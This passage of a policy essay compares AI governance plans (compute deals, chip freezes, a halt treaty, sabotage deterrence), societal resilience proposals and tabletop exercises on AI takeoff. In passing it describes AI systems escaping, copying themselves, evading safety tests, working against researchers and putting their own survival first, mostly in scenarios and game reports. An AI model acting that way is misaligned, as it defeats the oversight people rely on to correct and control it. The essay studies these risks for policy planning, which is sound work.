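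Under Plan A, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, roughly a hundredfold in total. Growth then slows, but the stock grows another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff about five times faster. By that estimate, takeoff would be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) in 2033 and 625 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5) in 2040. Davidson applies this calculation to a one-year takeoff, and the table shows the results for the other reference cases.

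| Takeoff with 2030 chips | If the deal breaks in 2033 | If the deal breaks in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks (fast case) | 34 hours | 80 minutes |
| One year (middle case) | Two weeks | 14 hours |
| Ten years (slow case) | Five months | Six days |

The shortest times in the table are hard to believe. In the discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, one reader objects that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a company has. If such steps made up 5% of a one-year takeoff, they would take 18 days, and takeoff would last about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. The times in the table also depend on the estimate that takeoff runs five times faster with ten times as many chips. Under the square-root rule that Gan uses, a one-year takeoff would shrink to five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040. With either correction, the middle case still becomes something like the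 fast case.

Because companies publish their research, a violator could also immediately start using every algorithm the consortium had banned. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to attempt a violation.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the deal. Davidson points out that if an ordinary takeoff were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if scarce compute would otherwise have prevented a software-driven takeoff, Plan A could make one possible by removing that bottleneck. This is a serious objection to Plan A if takeoff would otherwise be slow.

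### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Davidson raises three doubts about enforcement. The first is whether the other country would notice a violation in time. If a takeoff lasts two weeks, a delay of several days could give the violator time to copy its model weights and algorithms to a safe place before it loses its data centres. The violator might also have millions of expert-level AI models looking for flaws in the monitoring system. Davidson would require all AI models to have safeguards against helping with such a search, though a government that planned to cheat might remove those safeguards.

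He also doubts that the other country could destroy the chips quickly. The violator could secretly disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Banning its forces from going anywhere near them would help. But the problem gets harder once a third power catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the US and the rest within reach of China, the US could not stop a European takeoff without China's help.

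Davidson worries most about whether leaders would choose to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects an attack to bring retaliation. In Plan A, the same expectation discourages enforcement. If the US cheated and China destroyed the US data centres, the US would destroy China's in return. Each country keeps a reserve of older chips, and the US reserve is much larger, so China's compute would fall from about half of the US total to a tenth. To stop the US from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

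Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat must have severe consequences, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over lesser disputes such as tariffs. Leaders would act only if they feared something worse, such as a rival about to gain total power. If they decided not to act, they would presumably have judged the danger moderate after years of slower progress and public debate about safety. He thinks this outcome would still be better than the current race.

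This answer is reasonable if leaders have time to judge the danger correctly. But Kokotajlo's own greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and in 2033 they might have only days to recognise the mistake. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the delay, but a single false alarm could then destroy much of two economies. The threat is most believable in the deal's first years, before countries depend on the new chips and the chips make takeoff very fast.

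### Freezing chips instead of algorithms

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If this deal broke down, countries would need years to build more data centres, so a new race would start with roughly the compute that existed when the ban began.

His main argument is that a chip freeze is easier to reverse than Plan A. If governments freeze chips and later find they need more compute for safety, they can start building. If they begin with Plan A and later find they cannot enforce it, they have to destroy data centres and factories their economies depend on.

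Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative", but he also argues that countries can destroy chips, whereas nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He thinks new kinds of algorithm are more likely than larger versions of current models to break existing safety methods. With plentiful compute, developers could use safe but inefficient methods, such as keeping models reasoning in readable text even if this took ten times as much compute as reasoning in a form that humans cannot follow. Davidson agrees that this is a major advantage of Plan A.

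Governments may also find chips easier to control than algorithmic progress. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter imagines an Indian company publishing an incomplete account of a training method that turns out to make models smarter. Two American companies copy it before the US regulator makes any progress with its Indian counterpart. World leaders discuss the dangers only months later. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, but trusts governments to control physical objects such as chips and the machines that make them.

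Which plan is better depends partly on takeoff speed. If takeoff would be slow because chips are scarce, a freeze would keep that limit in place, while Plan A would remove it. If software alone could produce superintelligence in five weeks, the necessary chips already exist, so restricting algorithms matters more. Governments would have to choose before knowing which was true. Freezing both chips and algorithms would be safer than either plan alone, but harder to get countries to accept.

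### Hidden projects

Some chips would stay hidden under any agreement. The AI Futures Project examines a secret Chinese project with the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s by early 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The group puts the secret project's chance of success below 10%, since it would have to avoid detection and make progress fast enough. One commenter on the group's announcement replied that China might cheat anyway, because the deal slows the US even if the secret project fails.

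Kokotajlo argues that hidden projects are fairly easy to contain if takeoff is slow and compute matters a great deal, but much more dangerous if takeoff is fast. The group estimates that takeoff lasts five times as long for each tenfold reduction in compute, so a hidden project with a hundredth of a leading company's compute would take 25 times as long. In the middle case, its takeoff would last 25 years, long enough for intelligence agencies to find the project or for the open projects to stay ahead. In the fast case, it would last about two and a half years.

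These times could be shorter in practice, because a hidden project could use all the research that Plan A makes public. Astral Codex Ten puts the group's estimate at more than a decade. Ordinary computers are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across separate sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could organise that in secret.

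### A halt with no end date

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop AI development before models can automate AI research. Their proposed treaty, a detailed version of Plan S, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow specialised AI for uses such as self-driving cars.

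Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half its rated speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need four years to train a model at the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If that continues, then after three years 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under two months.

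The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a single discovery could still undermine the treaty. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

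The US and China would lead the coalition and persuade or pressure other states to join. If a state cheated, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. They would have more time to respond than under Plan A, because a violator would have to develop AI that could automate research before takeoff could begin. In late 2026, forecasters expect this step to take about a year with unrestricted research. This extra time will shrink as models improve, so the treaty would protect less if countries signed it later.

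Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that countries should sign an agreement before anyone had trained a model that could substantially automate AI development. Once such a model existed, governments would have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections. METR's finding that AI has probably helped double Anthropic's pace suggests that such a model is close.

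The halt would continue until alignment researchers had a record of success lasting years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say this could take decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they don't expect automated safety research to reliably shorten the wait. The treaty would depend on leaders staying afraid of superintelligence throughout the halt, which would bring them no growing income from better AI.

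Kokotajlo mainly objects that a halt would eventually collapse and the race would resume. He would consider switching to Plan S if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expects Plan A to fail as written, but he thinks it could produce the evidence that persuades leaders to choose a shutdown. Leaders would have to believe that evidence and act on it before takeoff, when the world would have far more chips than it does today.

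Stockpiled chips could also be a problem for this treaty, because it lets countries keep existing chips and make more. If the stock grew only tenfold during the halt, a one-year takeoff would shrink to about ten weeks. A commenter on *AI 2040* proposes destroying many of the chips, the factories and the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. The commenter estimates that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again if the treaty broke down. Scher and colleagues also think rebuilding could take a decade or more, but they chose a milder treaty because it seemed more politically realistic.

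The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply chain might be at least as good as Plan A, but it worries that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain a bigger advantage if everyone else had stopped. The commenter answered that chips wear out after about five years and that a secret superintelligence could do less harm in a world without huge data centres and robot factories.

### Deterrence without a treaty

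*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, which should discourage them all from trying. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists possible methods, from spying and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and their supply chains. Plan A's threat of destruction is a version of the same idea in which the two sides agree on the targets in advance.

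MAIM can work without a treaty, but states still have to prepare for it. They need spies or technical access inside rival projects, a shared understanding of what would provoke an attack, and weapons they can use at short notice. An attacker also has to act before the rival copies its model elsewhere or builds AI that can defend against the attack. Since takeoff could happen entirely inside existing data centres, a government without a source inside the company might learn of it too late.

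*To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) unrealistic and warns that the AI race gives states a growing reason to strike first. It proposes making AI systems harder to destroy instead. This might reduce the temptation to attack, but it would also weaken MAIM, which works only while every project remains vulnerable to sabotage.

Another reason for doubt is that the US never attacked the Soviet nuclear programme, even though, as a commenter on *AI 2040* points out, some people seriously advocated preventive war. States usually prefer interference that they can deny and that is unlikely to provoke retaliation. Such attacks might delay a project by a few weeks without stopping it.

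MAIM could last for a decade because it doesn't rely on a treaty that could expire. But if AI improves gradually, no single step may seem worth a war. Each side would also have years to hide and protect its data centres, and any misunderstanding during those years could start a conflict.

### What takeoff speed does to each plan

In the fast case, Plan A fails unless it is in force before takeoff begins. Even then, it would stop a violator only if the other side could detect the violation and respond within hours. A hidden project could also succeed in a few years. MIRI's treaty has the best chance of working, because it would apply before AI can fully automate research. But it too would have to be in force by then, and sanctions would be too slow once a five-week takeoff had begun. A version of the treaty that dismantled the chip supply chain would be stronger. Governments could attempt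 sabotage without a treaty, but would probably recognise the danger too late.

In the slow case, governments would have time to negotiate, build reliable inspections and look for hidden projects. Any deal would have to survive two or three US presidential elections, and the economic growth that is supposed to sustain Plan A might not arrive. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten complains that neither Plan A nor Plan S adequately covers what to do if recursive self-improvement stalls or slows. Plan A could do harm by stockpiling chips, so Davidson's freeze would suit this case better, though the freeze would still slow useful applications of AI.

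The world could lose the most from MIRI's treaty if takeoff is slow, because it would give up the benefits of better AI for decades even though ten years of gradual progress might have been enough to make AI safe. Leaders could not easily find out whether the halt was necessary, because it would also prevent the experiments they might learn this from. Preparing for a treaty means giving up much less than signing one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster work on verification among measures that would have little downside even if automated AI research turned out to be unlikely. Governments could fund that work now and decide later how strict a treaty they need, provided takeoff does not begin first.

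## Preparing society to absorb failures

Treaties, laws and company policies mostly aim to control which AI models people build, or how fast. Other plans assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and aim to limit the damage. For example, a hospital that can restore its computers after a cyberattack can recover whichever model the attacker used. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. These plans don't depend on predicting the speed of takeoff, but people need time to build the defences.

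### Why AI might spread slowly

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change the economy as profoundly and about as slowly as electricity did. A better model has little effect until someone turns it into a useful product, people learn to use it and organisations rearrange their work around it. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

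AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from repeated attempts, but they took more than two decades because every attempt had to be safe on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of AI research matters much less than the speed of adoption, because AI does good or harm only when people deploy it. If they are right, society would have years to decide what the new models are allowed to do, even after a five-week takeoff inside a data centre.

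This argument is weaker for misuse and accidents than for sudden unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A model can also cause trouble before anyone deploys it, as the OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September did while still in training.

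They disagree with most of the AI safety field about superintelligence. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power by limiting its access and keeping control of important decisions. They also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI tools themselves. For example, they predict it will not be meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

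Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement has shifted slightly. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the same framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This exception is close to the fast-takeoff case. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will gather evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other subjects.

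### Resilience instead of bans

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so everyone relying on it is exposed at once if a model leaks or training becomes cheaper. Governments would also need increasingly intrusive controls to maintain that barrier, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

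Resilience means spreading defences beyond the AI model itself. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's, but email filters and secure browsers can stop an attack whoever wrote the message. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching it. Governments did not ban computers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that, for years, automated tools have been far better than humans at finding some kinds of flaw. Although anyone could download these tools, they mainly helped defenders.

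That history is encouraging, but those tools only found flaws. OpenAI's Astra can also exploit them with little human guidance, so attackers need less skill. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

They also claim that resilience is the sounder choice when experts disagree about the future. Estimates of catastrophic risk differ by orders of magnitude, and no record of similar events exists to check them against. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies:

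- protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets
- building technical expertise in government and funding research on AI risks
- setting up early warning systems, defences against known dangers and protection for whistleblowers
- promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators

The claim is convincing for the first three groups but fails for the fourth, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it. They also concede in their newsletter guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. A policy can help in every possible future and still be far too weak for the worst one, so the argument is a stronger case for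 adding resilience to other plans than for replacing them.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also rejects permanent bans as a defence against misuse. She notes that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Export controls can limit who builds the next frontier model, but they cannot stop someone with eight chips in a basement from reproducing an old capability.

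The period Toner calls an adaptation buffer begins when a capability appears at the frontier, or when someone can clearly forecast it, and ends when the capability is cheap and widespread. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help infrastructure operators rework their security. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and evaluators can do so by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

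The buffer may already be short. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that publicly available capabilities were at most a few months behind the frontier, counting both models that people can use online and models they can download.

The next table assumes a gap of four months at the 2025 pace. If every developer speeds up equally, the gap shrinks to 12 days in the middle case and 29 hours in the fast case. A forecast made a year's worth of progress earlier would extend the buffer to 16 months in the slow case, seven weeks in the middle case and five days in the fast case. The task times are also assumptions, since real times vary widely.

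| Task | Assumed time | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch software that updates automatically | One week | In time | In time | Too late |
| Distribute protective equipment already in storage | Two weeks | In time | Only with the forecast | Too late |
| Patch systems in hospitals and power grids | Three months | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Build a new stockpile of protective equipment | One year | Only with the forecast | Too late | Too late |

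AI could write software patches faster, but a hospital still has to test them and take its systems offline to install them, and a mask factory can't suddenly run ten times as fast. Even if takeoff is slow, stockpiling requires someone to act on a forecast before the danger is visible.

A fast takeoff could also lengthen the buffer if the leading company alone sped up and nobody stole its model weights. Suppose a capability lies two years of progress beyond the start of takeoff. In the fast case, the leader would reach it in about a week, while developers still working at the 2025 pace would need two years and four months. Defenders would benefit from this delay only if the company told them what its models could do. The leader would also have superintelligence for most of that time, which would be a much bigger danger than misuse by others.

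If several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control all arrived within a few years, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She is also much less confident that adaptation would help against machines more capable than people, because humanity has no experience with them.

### Agreeing in advance how to respond

Defenders can easily waste a short buffer arguing about who should act. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would work together if prevention failed. For example, current policies contain no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself there. Mengesha credits these policies with firm commitments to halt if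 safeguards are missing, but Anthropic had weakened its commitment by February 2026, so prevention is less reliable than Mengesha assumes.

Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. Everyone benefits if society can handle a crisis, but the company that slows down or keeps emergency staff bears the cost. Uncertainty about what others will do makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, players invested too little to avert a catastrophe when they did not know its threshold, even though they preferred to cooperate.

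The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of possible crises.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans for each one. A plan specifies what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit.
3. The authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
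4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios and plans.

Suppose an AI company plans to report an escaped model within an hour, but the cloud provider plans to wait for a government order before shutting down the model's accounts. If the agency that issues the order plans to hold its first meeting after three days, the model will keep running until then. Someone comparing the three plans before an emergency could find this delay. Under incident-reporting laws, by contrast, officials learn about incidents that have already happened.

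The design borrows from older systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so people in different countries can understand a report without debating its terms. The International Health Regulations require countries to report warnings of disease outbreaks within fixed times. US infrastructure protection gives each sector a lead agency, which brings companies together before a crisis. Mengesha concedes that AI is a harder case, because its harms often fit no clear category and the older systems built up trust over decades.

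The registry's main weakness is that an organisation could file an impressive plan that it is unable or unwilling to carry out. OpenAI's plan, for example, would presumably have included the automatic stop that failed in September. Discussing the plan around a table might not have revealed the fault, so organisations would also have to test their shutdown systems by actually running them.

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act. Companies might still lobby for easy scenarios or withhold facts that would help competitors, and officials might treat a full registry as proof that they are prepared. A first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular drills, so one country could start without waiting for a treaty. If takeoff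 is fast, the registry would help most if the plans contained automatic actions, because a plan to call a meeting saves very little time.

### Harms with no trigger

Some harms might happen without clear warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in capability or an AI takeover. On this argument, institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and votes and consumer choices lose influence.

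Losses in one area can cause losses in another. A company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to influence politics, and AI-made culture can change what voters want. Fixing one area may also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people without jobs, those people depend for their income on a government that needs them less and less. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role as stopgaps.

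A fast takeoff would be over before much of this could happen. In a slow one, AI could replace a large share of human work while every model stayed below the capability thresholds. Slow adoption would delay the harm but not necessarily prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions can wear down society's resilience until a single event causes a catastrophe. A country could therefore enter a crisis with well-patched computers but too little trust or money to cope.

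Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which can slow or reverse the spread of a technology. The objection is reasonable, and a slow takeoff would leave more time for resistance. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would weaken that need, so resistance has a better chance early on. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, which would test society's resilience.

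Patches and stockpiles do nothing against gradual disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor's first group of measures, which protects democracy and labour markets, is more relevant, and they also want stronger social safety nets. They consider these slow harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. A response registry could help if it included triggers for slow changes, such as a specified fall in workers' share of national income. Mengesha wants triggers based on effects on society as well as on technical tests, but a government would still have to be willing to act on them.

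### Defences built before and during takeoff

If takeoff is fast, defences that take years to build will fail unless they are ready when it begins. Backups, secure hospital systems, DNA screening and full stockpiles would still help against people who misuse AI, and governments could start on all of them now. These measures would do little against a superintelligence that resisted people, because it could search for weaknesses nobody had thought to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor have no plan for that situation because they don't believe it will arise.

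The approach works best in a slow takeoff. Ten years would be enough to replace old computer systems, fill stockpiles and practise emergency responses many times, and defenders could learn from each attack before the next capability spread. But electricity took forty years to make factories much more productive, so governments could not just leave society to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which requires new laws, steady funding and cooperation among many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies takes much less coordination. If governments did the work anyway, society could probably withstand most misuse and accidents. To prevent gradual disempowerment as well, governments would have to secure people's incomes and political influence while institutions still needed human workers.

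## What scenario exercises have shown

Nobody can test these plans in a real takeoff before one starts, so researchers and governments use written scenarios and tabletop games. A written scenario follows one possible course of events month by month or year by year. In a tabletop game, people play companies, governments and sometimes the AI itself, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. Both can reveal a step that a plan leaves out. But in most of them the organisers decide how fast AI improves, and the results depend on that choice.

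### AI 2027 and its two endings

The best-known written scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. The group wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, with no particular ending in mind, then discarded the draft and started again. A fictional US company automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Automated research comes some months after automated coding, so takeoff itself is shorter than in the middle case but longer than in the fast one.

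AI 2027 splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. Researchers have found signs that the company's newest model is working against them, the news has leaked, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee keeps using the model because China is close behind, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the model, brings in outside experts and has new models built whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, but people control it.

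The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, then added the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. The slowdown ending is therefore not evidence that a pause of a few months would be enough. The pause works because researchers in the story solve alignment in that time, but Lifland, one of the story's writers, now expects this to take many years.

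Writing a scenario can still expose a gap in a plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), an essay by the same group, recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. When the group tried this with a deal to pause AI, it found that the deal needed verification technology that did not yet exist. This finding doesn't depend on the rest of the story being likely, because anyone can check whether the technology exists.

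### Games that begin with automated coding

The AI Futures Project has also run more than 30 tabletop games, according to its *About Us* page. Each takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The games begin in April 2027 in the scenario, when a US company has just automated coding and China has stolen the model. The group starts there because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then.

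In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game in which he played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew on the scenario's schedule. Dice determined the AI's values, and in this game it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

Most of the group's games end with superintelligence. In some, governments react too late and leave power to the leading company. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

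Two variants suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which country wants to slow down. In one, the US had an unusually capable government that feared AI and led an international pause, and people easily kept control. In the other, China's leaders were the capable and fearful ones, everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. Play began about nine months before superintelligence. China had nothing to offer the US, which was ahead and unworried, and could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil. American companies' safety tests also missed the danger because they looked for blatantly bad actions, which this AI did not need to take.

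Kokotajlo thinks China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. Two games with assigned personalities can't show whether he is right, but they illustrate a problem for any treaty that governments start negotiating during takeoff. The leading country has the least reason to agree, and the others have little time to change its mind.

Intelligence Rising, another tabletop game, began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became more structured in 2019. Players run states, such as the US and China, or developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. They choose which research to fund, so they partly control the pace of development. Facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024, averaging about four and a half hours each. Races between players made the situation less stable. Players reached international agreements but struggled to maintain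 them, and unexpected crises could change the course of development. These are the facilitators' observations and may partly reflect the game's rules.

### Officials in a simulated emergency

RAND's games are shorter and focus on what a government would do in a crisis. By October 2025 the organisation had run 52 games with nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the programme. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. A typical game lasts two hours and has two rounds, and players usually act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

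*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four games about a rogue AI, played over two months from the spring of 2025. About a third of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the organisers reveal that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

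In the first round, players had trouble choosing a response because the best options for different attackers were incompatible. If China had attacked, they would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to stop China from moving on Taiwan. But if an AI had escaped, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks.

In all four games, the players also wanted to shut down infected machines but lacked the means. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could organise a shutdown. A shutdown would have required cooperation from the companies that built and used the machines, some of them abroad. The players had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started from the government's general list of critical sectors.

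Players found some measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. Officials could respond faster by taking these steps before investigators had identified the attacker. In the fast case, the week between the two rounds would be a fifth of the takeoff. Real investigators might also need more than a week, since the organisers of the game told players who was responsible.

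*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six other RAND games that bear more directly on speed. In these games, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, then an American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, which the government could take only by bypassing its normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China.

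If real officials disagreed in the same way, they could lose days deciding whether they were in a fast takeoff before discussing what to do. They would also have to break their own rules to act quickly, unless they already had emergency procedures.

The best evidence from 2026 comes from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues), which describes one game each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the games with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI company. Criminals were using the company's model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the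 government's influence over the first company no longer helped.

Even in the first round, using that influence was painful because it meant admitting a mistake and harming a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. The officials also had no agreed definition of a national AI emergency, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the company's account of the risks, and they did not know how exposed their country's infrastructure was. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis.

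These difficulties support the idea of a registry of response plans, because the officials could have agreed beforehand on most of what they lacked. They asked for clear triggers, independent experts who could test models, and arrangements for getting information from developers. They also found that specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than silence or a broad public warning.

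Players in a different kind of crisis also wanted earlier warning. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to design, with 119 participants, including senior government officials. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance, which would give earlier warning of a pandemic but would not help anyone notice a takeoff inside a data centre.

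Organisers tend to draw urgent conclusions from such exercises. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with Canada's government in spring 2025, and the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments act immediately. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND games, as well as interviews and earlier research. It concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, and that businesses and civil society could fill some of the gaps.

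### Scenarios that vary the speed

The exercises so far each assume one pace or leave it in the background. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, deliberately varied the pace in *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete.

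CFG started with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make research at least three times faster, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into a few stories. Twenty outside experts, none from industry, commented on the drafts.

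| Scenario | Initial yearly growth in training compute | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | A bright winter, Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | 3 times | The agent economy, Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | Licensed utopia, Unstable pause |
| Arms race | 3.25 times | Hot war, Multipolar world |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | The cognitive revolution, Loss of control |

The growth rates are fairly similar, so the scenarios differ mainly in how much AI contributes to research. In Take-off, the leading company publicly announces in late 2027 that it has reached AGI, but the model it releases is already five months out of date, so governments that waited for public evidence would lose those months. By the summer of 2028, two companies have almost fully automated their research, and superintelligent models are on the market about six months later.

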